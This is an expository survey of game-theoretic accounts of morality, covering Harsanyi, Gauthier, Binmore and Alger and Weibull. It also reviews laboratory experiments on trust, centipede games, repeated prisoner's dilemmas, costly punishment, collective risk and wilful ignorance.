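Players in Harsanyi's Bayesian games know who they are when they choose, but he thought moral judgment should set that knowledge aside. To judge an arrangement morally, in his view, you should ask how much you would like it if you had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes, values and circumstances. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, explains that an impartial observer who follows the usual theory of rational choice under uncertainty will rank arrangements by their average utility.

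In the prisoner's dilemma, an observer who is equally likely to be Claudia or Laura expects a payoff of 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so she favours mutual cooperation. If defecting on a cooperator brought 5 instead of 3, she would expect 2.5 when Laura always exploits Claudia, and would prefer this to mutual cooperation. She would also consider it exactly as good as an arrangement in which the two women take turns exploiting each other.

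The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but gave priority to whoever is worst off, which would rule out leaving Claudia with 0. Harsanyi objected that this absolute priority could have extreme consequences, perhaps even civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark reply in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that economists have often applied Rawls's principle to taxation without extreme results, because taxes that discourage the rich from earning can leave less for the poor.

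Harsanyi also had an argument that needs no imaginary observer. If each person's preferences between gambles and society's preferences between them are all rational in the usual sense, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider Harsanyi's case for adding up well-being perhaps the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century, and suspect that ethicists neglected it because of the mathematics.

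Amartya Sen doubted that these utilities measure well-being. A soldier who would rather accept certain injury than gamble on a clean escape may think injury isn't so bad, or he may hate gambling, and we can't tell which from his utilities. The observer also has to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi thought we can do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, because well-being depends on people's biological and social characteristics in the same way for everyone.

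In *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game*, Molavi Vasséi sees a close but intricate connection between the observer's equal chances of being anyone and the common prior. The two still need different defences, because a common prior is supposed to explain what players believe about one another, whereas nobody believes that they might turn out to be someone else. The equal chances express a commitment to count everyone equally, so someone who lacks that commitment won't find them persuasive.

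### Choosing a code for everyone

Even people who agree on what is best for society may disagree about how to pursue it. An *act utilitarian* does whatever will produce the most good in the situation at hand. A *rule utilitarian* follows the rule that would produce the most good if all morally motivated people followed it. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi (1985) describes the two as solving different problems, because act utilitarians take other people's strategies as given, while rule utilitarians assume that all rule utilitarians will use the same strategy.

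Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, used voting to show that act and rule utilitarians can behave differently. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* quotes one of his later examples, in which a thousand voters all want a measure that will pass only if every one of them votes. Voting is a slight nuisance, and they can't communicate. Harsanyi argued that act utilitarians will vote only if they are reasonably sure that the other 999 will, so the measure will probably fail. Rule utilitarians compare everyone voting with nobody voting, so they all vote.

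The post gives an example to test this. Each voter loses 1 by voting, and the measure is worth 2,000 in total but passes only if all 1,000 people vote. If the other 999 vote, one more vote produces a net gain of 1,999; otherwise it loses 1. An act utilitarian should therefore vote if there is at least a one in 2,000 chance that all the others will, which is far less than being reasonably sure of it.

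Harsanyi was wrong about the odds, but act utilitarians can still end up in a bad equilibrium. If they expect one another to stay at home, each does the most good by staying at home too. A reader of the post pointed out an even worse equilibrium, in which each votes with a probability of about 99.2 per cent. The chance that the other 999 all vote is then exactly one in 2,000, so nobody can do more good by changing their plan. About 992 people vote, and the measure almost always fails.

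The post also objects that if someone is likely to be ill on the day, people who always vote will waste much effort. If each voter has a one in a thousand chance of being ill, the measure will pass only 37 per cent of the time, and the average benefit of about 735 won't make up for the 999 journeys. But this objection applies only to the rule "always vote", and a rule utilitarian who knew about the risk of illness would choose a different rule.

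Harsanyi's 1977 paper also describes an election in which some people always vote for the worse of two candidates, and enough rule utilitarians turn out to defeat them. Feddersen and Sandroni (2005), in *The Calculus of Ethical Voting*, object that he doesn't explain why anyone supports the worse candidate. If everyone agreed about social welfare, a single vote could elect the better candidate. In their own model, two groups with different values each follow the rule they consider best, given what the other group does. The smaller group turns out at a higher rate, but the larger one is still more likely to win.

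Harsanyi thought the main advantage of rules was their effect on people's expectations and incentives. Suppose Laura has promised to help Claudia with the harvest. On the day, she can give Claudia help worth 2 or a stranger help worth 3. An act utilitarian would help the stranger. If Claudia knows that Laura decides this way, she can't rely on Laura's promises, so she has less reason to plant an extra field or to help Laura first.

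By harvest day, however, Claudia has already planted the field. If nobody will find out why Laura stayed away, she does more good by helping the stranger. Critics ask why someone who cares about doing good should stick to a rule in such a case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists this objection as "rule worship". It also lists the opposite worry, that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. This would happen if its rules allowed an exception whenever breaking them did more good.

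Harsanyi's answer was to have people commit to a moral code. In his 1992 model, as Weymark describes it, they first choose the code together and then pursue their own interests within its limits. But the model assumes that the code will bind them. As in Kavka's toxin puzzle, the benefits come from being committed, and Laura still needs a reason to act on the commitment once she has them. Feddersen and Sandroni note that Harsanyi's rule utilitarians receive an extra payoff for following the best rule. That gives them a reason to follow it, but gives none to someone who doesn't already care about the rule. Harsanyi might have accepted this, since he held that moral rules tell people what to do if they want a certain end.

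### Cooperating with other cooperators

Gauthier wanted to persuade the Foole too. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he contrasted *straightforward maximisers*, who always do what is best for them at the time, with *constrained maximisers*, who do their part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if they expect the others to do theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a constrained maximiser cooperates with someone she takes to be another constrained maximiser and defects on anyone else.

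If everyone's disposition is visible, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constrained maximiser then never does worse than a straightforward one and sometimes does better. So a person who cares only about her own payoff has reason to become a constrained maximiser.

In reality, people can see each other's dispositions only partly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, let *p* be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, let *q* be the chance that she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. In all other cases both defect and get 1. Their expected payoffs are then

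constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*.

A constrained maximiser gains 1 by cooperating with another and loses 1 when exploited, while the exploiter gains 2. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if *rp* > 2*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If constrained maximisers make up half the population, they do better than the others only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. Suppose the chance of recognising one another, *p*, is 0.6 and the chance of being fooled, *q*, is 0.15, a ratio of four. They then average 1.225, against 1.15 for the others. If their share drops to a quarter, the required ratio rises to five, and they average about 1.04, against 1.08 for the others. With these values of *p* and *q*, they do better only when they make up more than a third of the population.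 The ratio must be above two even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser.

People who can't tell the two dispositions apart have a ratio of one, which is never enough. *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization* similarly finds that players who choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it have an advantage over ordinary players only if they can identify whom they are playing against.

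Critics doubt that people can reliably recognise such dispositions. Gauthier doesn't need perfect recognition, but straightforward maximisers have good reason to imitate constrained ones, as an ordinary Laura imitates tit-for-tat, and successful imitation raises *q*. Critics also ask what it means to bind yourself to a disposition, and whether an act becomes rational because it follows from a disposition that was worth having. For example, a chain store known to fight every rival, whatever the losses, would seldom have to fight, but if a rival opened a shop by mistake, a price war would still waste money.

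Gauthier's argument shows why someone might want to be trustworthy and to raise trustworthy children. It is a weaker answer to the Foole, who has already received Claudia's help and asks why he should return it now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and others who revise the theory of rational choice in this way have replied carefully to their critics but haven't satisfied them.

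### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) presents a moral theory in which no one has to act against their own interests. Binmore treats social life as an indefinitely repeated game, which has a vast number of equilibria by the folk theorem. People need a way to settle on one of them, and he argues that our sense of fairness evolved for this purpose.

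He agrees with Harsanyi and Rawls that people judge fairness by imagining they don't know which position they will occupy, but he regards this as an evolved habit. This habit can only select arrangements that people will keep to without outside enforcement. In the game where defecting on a cooperator brings 5, Laura can't exploit Claudia in every round, because Claudia would get more by defecting too. But Laura could exploit Claudia in 78 of every 100 rounds and let Claudia exploit her in the other 22. The folk theorem allows this arrangement, in which Claudia averages 1.1 and Laura 3.9.

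Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between this arrangement and taking equal turns, since she expects 2.5 from both. If Claudia and Laura toss a coin for the better role and Claudia loses, she has good reason to call for another toss, and nobody can make her accept the first. Binmore concludes that people with no outside authority will agree only to terms they would accept in either role, which here means taking equal turns. He thinks that if an authority could enforce the result of the toss, they would choose as utilitarians do.

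Skyrms's evolutionary models suggest how a habit of equal division might arise. Two people each claim a third, a half or two thirds of some good, and get what they claim only if the claims add up to no more than the whole. Someone who claims a third always gets it, but someone who claims two thirds gets it only when the other person claims a third. If more successful claims spread, most starting populations end up with everyone claiming half. In simulations by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them did so when people were somewhat more likely than chance to meet others who made the same claim.

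Equal division is harder to define when people's positions differ, as they did for Braithwaite's pianist and trumpeter. Theorists have proposed several ways to divide the gains from an agreement, but each violates some condition that seems reasonable. Under John Nash's solution, for example, a person may end up worse off when the options improve for everyone. Choosing between these solutions means deciding which condition matters most, which is partly a moral judgement.

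Binmore's account also seems to leave little protection for those who can neither help nor retaliate. If Claudia has nothing Laura wants and can't retaliate, Laura can ignore her, and no equilibrium between them will give Claudia much. Binmore can reply that he is describing the morality people have, not the one they ought to have. But then we can't use his theory to judge whether an established custom that favours the strong is wrong.

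### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives would survive if people couldn't see each other's preferences and the more successful preferences spread. They distinguish between *material payoff*, which determines how well a type reproduces or attracts imitators, and *utility*, which determines what its members choose. Almost any utility function can enter the contest. The one that stands out is

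*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *κ*)*π*(*x*, *y*) + *κπ*(*x*, *x*),

where *x* is your own action, *y* is the other player's, and *π* is your material payoff. The first part is what you actually get, and the second is what you would get if the other person did the same as you. The weight *κ* (kappa), between 0 and 1, is your degree of morality.

With the standard payoffs, this gives the following utilities:

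| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 2*κ* |
| **You defect** | 3 − 2*κ* | 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if 2 ≥ 3 − 2*κ*, and against a defector if 2*κ* ≥ 1. Both conditions reduce to *κ* ≥ 1/2. Someone above this threshold cooperates whatever she expects the other to do. The conscientious Claudia was different, because she felt no guilt about defecting on a defector.

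Evolution favours such people only if they tend to meet their own kind. Suppose everyone defects, and a few cooperators appear who meet one another with probability *σ* (sigma), perhaps because new habits spread within families or villages. They average 2*σ* while the defectors get 1, so they spread if *σ* is above one half. In a population of cooperators, a few defectors who meet one another with the same probability average 3 − 2*σ* while the cooperators get 2, so the defectors spread if *σ* is below one half. Alger and Weibull's general result is that the stable degree of morality equals this probability, so pure selfishness survives if *σ* is zero. Unlike Gauthier's cooperators, these people don't have to recognise who else will cooperate.

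A much smaller degree of morality can sometimes change what people do. *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth* (Alger and Laslier, 2021) models an election that a majority loses because it splits its votes between two similar candidates. Suppose one has 35 per cent support, the other 25, and their common opponent 40. A supporter of the weaker candidate asks what would happen if a share *κ* of that candidate's supporters switched to the stronger one. If *κ* is above 0.2, the stronger candidate would win, so she has reason to switch. Her morality is less demanding than that of Harsanyi's rule utilitarians because she considers only her own payoff and imagines only some of the others doing as she does.

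Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem. They repaired the theorem by restricting the kinds of newcomer that may appear, but showed that the result fails if players may randomise or settle into different roles. Ordinary altruists, who put a weight on the other person's actual payoff, can then be more stable. In the prisoner's dilemma these altruists also cooperate when that weight is at least one half, since cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

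The two motives lead to different choices in the volunteer's dilemma, where one helper is enough. Suppose each of two bystanders must either help or stay back, and both motives have a weight of one half. An altruist who knows that the other bystander will help stays back, since helping would only waste 1. Someone with Alger and Weibull's utility function helps anyway, because she also considers what she would get if both stayed back, which is nothing. Two such people both help and get a total of 6, instead of the 7 they would get if only one helped.

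Akdeniz and colleagues report mixed biological evidence. Humans don't meet their genetic kin more often than other species do, though culture may bring like-minded people together. We are also unusually good at working out what others want, and our moral concern extends to strangers. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people who choose their own partners. When preferences are hidden, only those who strongly favour their own kind can prevail, which does not easily explain a morality that is supposed to apply to everyone.

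Alger and Weibull call a person with *κ* = 1 *Homo kantiensis*, after Kant's demand that we act only on principles we could will as universal laws. The connection is loose, since Kant wasn't asking which universal law would give the highest payoff. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) cites the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that this sort of reasoning is magical thinking, because people act as if their own choice could determine what others do. The objection doesn't refute Alger and Weibull, whose players can know that the other person may defect. These players care about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and evolution can favour that concern in players who have no mistaken beliefs.

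### Is the morality already in the payoffs?

A payoff is supposed to include everything a player cares about. If Laura keeps her promise because guilt would lower her payoff by 2 if she broke it, the game shows how her conscience affects her choice but does not explain why she has one. Piper made a similar objection to Ullmann-Margalit, and it applies to any model that explains moral behaviour by adding a reward for behaving morally. Feddersen and Sandroni's model excludes voters who simply like high turnout, because including them would be "assuming what we are trying to explain".

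Alger and Weibull's theory best avoids assuming the morality it is meant to explain. Its material payoffs contain no morality, and moral preferences have to survive in competition with selfish ones. Binmore can also begin with ordinary interests, because on his account morality affects which equilibrium people choose, not how much they value its results. Gauthier begins with ordinary interests too, but he has to revise the usual theory of rational choice to derive morality from them.

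These replies answer the charge of circularity, but they don't show that morality is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even if Gauthier's constrained maximisation would evolve, and would benefit everyone who had it, acting on it might still not be rational. Its benefits to the people who cooperate also wouldn't make it fair to everyone else. For example, two farmers can keep every promise to each other while both let their cattle trample the crops of a third, who is too weak to stop them.

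Harsanyi's theory does count the third farmer, because it assumes impartiality from the start and the impartial observer might turn out to be him. This assumption is hardly a problem for Harsanyi, since he used games to work out what impartial people should do, not to prove that anyone must be impartial. His aim is more modest than Gauthier's but seems a better use of game theory, which can show whether a moral code would achieve its purpose and whether people would have reason to break it.

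## Experiments and field studies with people

To study whether people break a moral code when they have reason to, economists usually pay volunteers according to what they and their partners choose. The volunteers stay anonymous, so nobody can reward or punish them afterwards. The experimenter controls the payments but not the volunteers' preferences, so the experiment specifies what Bonanno calls a game-frame rather than a game. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether someone who gives up money for a stranger has reasoned badly, or has reasoned well and cares about the stranger.

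### Trusting a stranger with ten dollars

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran a version of the Foole's game in which the first player chooses how much to entrust to the second. Each first player received $10 and could send any part of it to a partner in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. No one, including the experimenters, could match a decision to a name, which ruled out reputation, contracts and revenge. A partner who cares only about money will return nothing, so a first player who expects this should send nothing.

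According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent something. The average was $5.16, and five people sent all $10. Of the 28 second players who were sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the first player had sent. This looks like Harsanyi's mixed population, in which a first player can't tell the types apart and faces a nearly even bet. On average, senders lost about 50 cents, although those who sent exactly $5 got back $7.17.

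Berg and her colleagues then showed the results to 28 new pairs before they played. First players sent only 20 cents more on average, but partners returned $1.80 more, so trusting now brought an average profit of $1.10. The evidence for the higher returns was weak, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, passed such a record through five successive groups in Montreal and California. They expected behaviour to become more uniform with each group. It generally did, but the pattern was weaker and more mixed than in the original data.

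The basic trust-game finding is much more robust. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends on whether their partner is real or simulated, and on whether the experimenters pay everyone or a random subset of players. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who concluded from a survey of such experiments that the return to trust is around zero. Sending money would therefore be a bad investment if profit were the only motive.

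The first player may also send money because she likes giving, and her partner may return some because he would have shared a windfall anyway. The game alone can't separate these motives from trust and gratitude, but it does show that a large minority of strangers will repay a favour when nobody can make them.

### Passing the money back and forth

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested a version of Rosenthal's game in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two pots of money. Taking ends the game. Passing doubles both pots and gives the other player the choice. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) calls the players Rita and Bruce. In the four-turn version with low stakes, the pots start at 40 cents and 10 cents:

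| Turn | Rita gets if the game ends here | Bruce gets | Takers predicted with 5% altruists | Takers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Rita) | $0.40 | $0.10 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 (Bruce) | $0.20 | $0.80 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 (Rita) | $1.60 | $0.40 | 86% | 65% |
| 4 (Bruce) | $0.80 | $3.20 | 86% | 75% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | | |

The last two columns give the share of players who take the money among those who reach that turn. By backward induction, Rita should take 40 cents at once. EconPort reports that first players took the money on the first turn in only 7 per cent of four-turn games, 1 per cent of six-turn games and 15 per cent of games with higher stakes. Each of the 138 students met a new opponent in every game, so nobody could build a reputation with any opponent across games. One student took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it.

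McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by supposing that a few players are altruists who always pass. They put the share at about 5 per cent, according to *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996). Even so few altruists can matter. At turn 3, Rita can take $1.60. If she passes, she gets $6.40 from an altruist and 80 cents from anyone else, so passing earns her the same on average as taking when the chance of an altruist is one in seven.

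If five of a hundred Bruces are altruists and 30 of the 95 selfish ones also pass at turn 2, the altruists make up five of the 35 who pass, or one in seven. Rita is then indifferent at turn 3, and she can pass just often enough to make the selfish Bruces indifferent too. Since 35 per cent of Bruces pass at turn 2, every Rita does better to pass at turn 1. The same would be true with any share of altruists above one in 49.

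These predictions are for players who never make mistakes, and real players took the money later than predicted. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore included random errors in their full model, which fitted the results well.

Their next experiment undermined the explanation. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, the two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger without adding any money. An altruist has no reason to pass here, and a fair-minded player should take the equal split at once. More than half the games still went beyond the first turn, though they ended soon afterwards. Palfrey and his colleagues turned to a model in which everyone makes mistakes, but fewer when they would lose more, and expects the same of others. The model was close to one Rosenthal had proposed in 1981, and it fitted both experiments without assuming any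 altruists.

The second experiment shows that mistakes are common, but it doesn't show that altruists are rare, because altruists would behave like everyone else in that game. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine kept private motives in the model and let them range from altruism to spite. He estimated how common each motive was from choices on the last turn of the centipede game and from ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The same distribution predicted play on earlier turns of the centipede game and in some public goods games reasonably well.

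Two studies of chess players in the centipede game found conflicting evidence on whether skilled reasoners behave as Aumann's theorem predicts. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that chess players at tournaments stopped at once in 69 per cent of games. Students stopped at once more often when they knew they were facing a chess player, so beliefs about the opponent mattered as well as skill. But in *Checkmate* (2011), Levitt, List and Sadoff found that only about 4 per cent of chess players stopped at the first turn. A player who can reason backwards may still not stop at once, because they may doubt that the opponent will reason the same way.

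### Creating the doubt on purpose

Kreps and colleagues had shown that selfish players may cooperate for most of a long game if each thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller tested this by varying how likely players were to meet such a partner. They divided players into four groups, and each player made 200 choices. As Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel describe in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), one group played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game, and another changed partners after every round. The other two groups also played ten-round games, but they knew that their partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. The chance of this was 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

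Cooperation was highest among players with the 50 per cent chance and lowest among those who changed partners every round. By the end of the session, play in all three repeated-game groups roughly followed the pattern that reputation theory predicts: more than 60 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, more than half were still cooperating six rounds in, and fewer than a tenth cooperated in the last.

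The group with the 0.1 per cent chance is harder to explain. With the standard payoffs, a chance that small should produce cooperation only if the game lasts about 21 rounds, and these games lasted ten. Yet this group cooperated about as much as the one that was never told about computers. Players in both groups must have believed that some *people* return favours. Andreoni and Miller call the tendency that players bring with them "homemade altruism". They found direct evidence of it in the group with constantly changing partners, where some cooperation persisted through all 200 rounds even though players had nothing to gain from a good reputation. So people who cooperate early in a game are partly imitating a type that does exist. The samples were small, however, with only 14 people in the ordinary repeated-game group.

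Cooper and colleagues also compared single rounds with ten-round games. People cooperated less in the single rounds, but the rate was still well above zero, which altruism can explain and reputation can't. Play in the ten-round games didn't closely match the reputation model, and the researchers concluded that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain all the results. Kahn and Murnighan, who also varied players' doubts about their rivals, found more cooperation than the reputation model predicts.

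A later experiment by Cox and colleagues, which Embrey and colleagues summarize, is harder to reconcile with reputation theory. One player moved first in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some first movers saw how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment, which should have removed much of the doubt that the theory says cooperation depends on. They cooperated more than first movers who didn't see this history. Cox and colleagues suggest that people plan to follow tit-for-tat until some chosen round and then defect, without thinking hard about their partner's plans.

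In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with a robot that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then defect for ever. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5 per cent to 76 per cent as the chance of another round rose, as the theory of permanent retaliation implies. But some people cooperated for a while and then tried to defect just before the game ended, although they couldn't know when it would end. Others went back to cooperating after they had defected, although the robot would never cooperate again. The researchers attribute these errors mainly to inattention.

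Generosity seems to matter most where self-interest gives no reason to cooperate. *Who cooperates in repeated games* compares people's choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how much they give away when dividing money with a stranger. Generous people cooperated more only in games with no cooperative equilibrium.

### What people learn from playing again

If people fail to reason backwards because the problem is unfamiliar, they should defect earlier as they gain experience. For decades the evidence on this conflicted. Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games, and the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later with experience, moving from before round 2 to after round 5.

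*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) resolves much of this conflict. The economists re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with more than 200 students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds. Players earned 51 points each per round if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

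To see what cooperation is worth, compare two plans: always defecting, and cooperating until the other player defects. In the easy game of four rounds, two people who follow the second plan get 4 × 51 = 204 each. Someone who always defects against such a partner gets 63 + 3 × 39 = 180, so cooperating gains 24. Against a partner who always defects, it loses 39 − 22 = 17. Cooperating is therefore the better bet if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 24), or 41 per cent. The same calculation for the other games gives this table:

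| Game | Gain with a cooperative partner | Loss with a defector | Chance needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 72 | 17 | 19% | 80% | 88% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 24 | 17 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 48 | 34 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 0 | 34 | 100% | 29% | 20% |

The researchers chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one would need the same chance of a tit-for-tat partner to make cooperation worthwhile. If people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should produce more first-round cooperation. There was no statistically significant difference. Length seems to matter mainly because it makes a good partner more valuable, as it did for Claudia when Laura might be a tit-for-tat player.

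Embrey and colleagues also found why the earlier studies had disagreed. At first, many people switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a simpler plan, which is to cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and to defect from then on. The share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 60 per cent in the first game to 85 per cent in the last. People look more cooperative when they give up erratic early defections, even if they haven't changed the round in which they mean to stop cooperating.

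Once people follow such plans, backward induction begins to apply, because the best reply to someone who will first defect in round 7 is to start defecting in round 6. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

This was too slow to reach the first round during an experiment, so the researchers estimated how each student learned and simulated further play. After a thousand games, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game was still above 80 per cent, though slowly falling, while in the other three games it soon dropped below 10 per cent. When the simulated students from the easy game played the difficult one, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than fifty games, which suggests that most of the difference was due to the payoffs rather than the people. Removing the most cooperative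 students from the simulation sped up the decline only slightly.

Cooperators had a larger role in an experiment that ran for weeks. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in the games, and then the timing largely stopped changing. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this lost them a good deal of money.

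These tests support reputation theory's explanation of why cooperation starts high in a long game and collapses near the end, and why it rises with the chance of meeting a reciprocator. The theory describes players' beliefs less well. In the model, players know from the start how common each type is, whereas real players revise their views of other people from one game to the next. Many players also turn out to be actual reciprocators, rather than self-interested players pretending to be.

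### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used the four-player public goods game described earlier. Their participants, 112 students in Zurich, played ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they couldn't. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, and the punisher had to pay for it.

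Contributions fell towards zero without punishment, but rose to almost the full amount with it in groups that stayed together. Punishment also greatly raised contributions in groups whose members changed every round, even though a punisher there could hardly expect to gain if the free-rider reformed. The threat to punish worked because enough people were willing to carry it out, which players who care only about money would not do. Second-order free-riding, a serious problem in theory, was mild in these groups.

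Punishment also destroys money, and over ten rounds the losses can cancel out much of what a group gains from cooperating. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, extended the game to fifty rounds and found that groups with punishment then earned much more than groups without it, because the threat alone was usually enough to sustain cooperation.

The results from Zurich do not hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same kind of game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. In some cities, people often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. This antisocial punishment was more common where surveys showed greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging,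 and where the rule of law was weaker. Some of it looked like revenge by people who had been fined themselves.

A theory in which punishers want to deter free-riders cannot explain this, but the finding fits the more general result that punishment can sustain almost any norm, including a norm against showing other people up. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) analysed 83 studies and found that punishment raised cooperation more where people generally trusted one another. For punishment to work well, a group may therefore already need some of the cooperative spirit that punishment is supposed to create.

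It is also unclear how much of the contributing is generous. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, who had people play the public goods game with computers as well as with other people. Behaviour that had looked like concern for others often seemed to come from misunderstanding how to make the most money. Confusion can't explain everything, because it gives people no reason to pay to punish a free-rider, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from contributions.

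### Saving for a shared disaster

Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran the original collective-risk game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Thirty groups of six students played for euros, with ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118 |
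| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73 |

People responded to the risk in the direction theory predicts, but seldom reached an equilibrium. When the risk was 10 per cent, they would have done best to give nothing, but they gave about €12 each, which left them with an average of €25 instead of €36. At 50 per cent, they would have kept an average of €20 each by either giving nothing or meeting the target, but the typical group gave most of the target amount and still missed it, which left each member with about €12 on average.

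At 90 per cent the target was clearly worth reaching, and the groups that failed came close, so indifference or a lack of public spirit is unlikely to explain their failure. Members seem to have waited for others to make up the shortfall until too few rounds remained. The theory doesn't explain how six people who can't talk to each other would come to expect an equal split.

Uncertainty about the danger can make this worse, depending on what people are unsure of. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, found that groups coped well when they didn't know how much a disaster would destroy, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. When the target is known, each person can see that falling short will bring the disaster. When it is uncertain, contributing a little less makes the disaster only slightly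 more likely, so the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Choosing not to know

Players in every Bayesian game so far have used information to choose better, but Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found people using ignorance to choose more selfishly. In the plain version of their experiment, one person chose between $6 for herself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. Of 19 people, 14 (74 per cent) chose the equal split.

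In the other version, the chooser still got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but she didn't know what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that A gave the stranger $1 and B gave $5, as before, or that the two amounts were swapped. She could click a button to find out for free. Of the 32 choosers, 14 didn't click. When A did leave the stranger with $1, only 6 of 16 choosers (38 per cent) chose the equal split.

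An ordinary model of altruism can't account for this. Suppose you value each dollar the stranger gets at *w* dollars of your own. If you know that A would hurt the stranger, A is worth 6 + *w* and B is worth 5 + 5*w*, so you choose B if *w* is above one quarter. If you don't look, the stranger gets $3 on average either way, so you choose A, which is worth 6 + 3*w*. If you look and *w* is above one quarter, you choose each option half the time, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average, more than the 6 + 3*w* you get by not looking.

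So anyone who would choose the equal split in the plain version should want to look, and only people who wouldn't choose it, and so have no use for the information, should stay ignorant. The equal split should be as common as before whenever the stranger's money is at stake. This holds for any payoffs that depend only on what people do and on the facts, because a player who gets free information in private can always ignore it.

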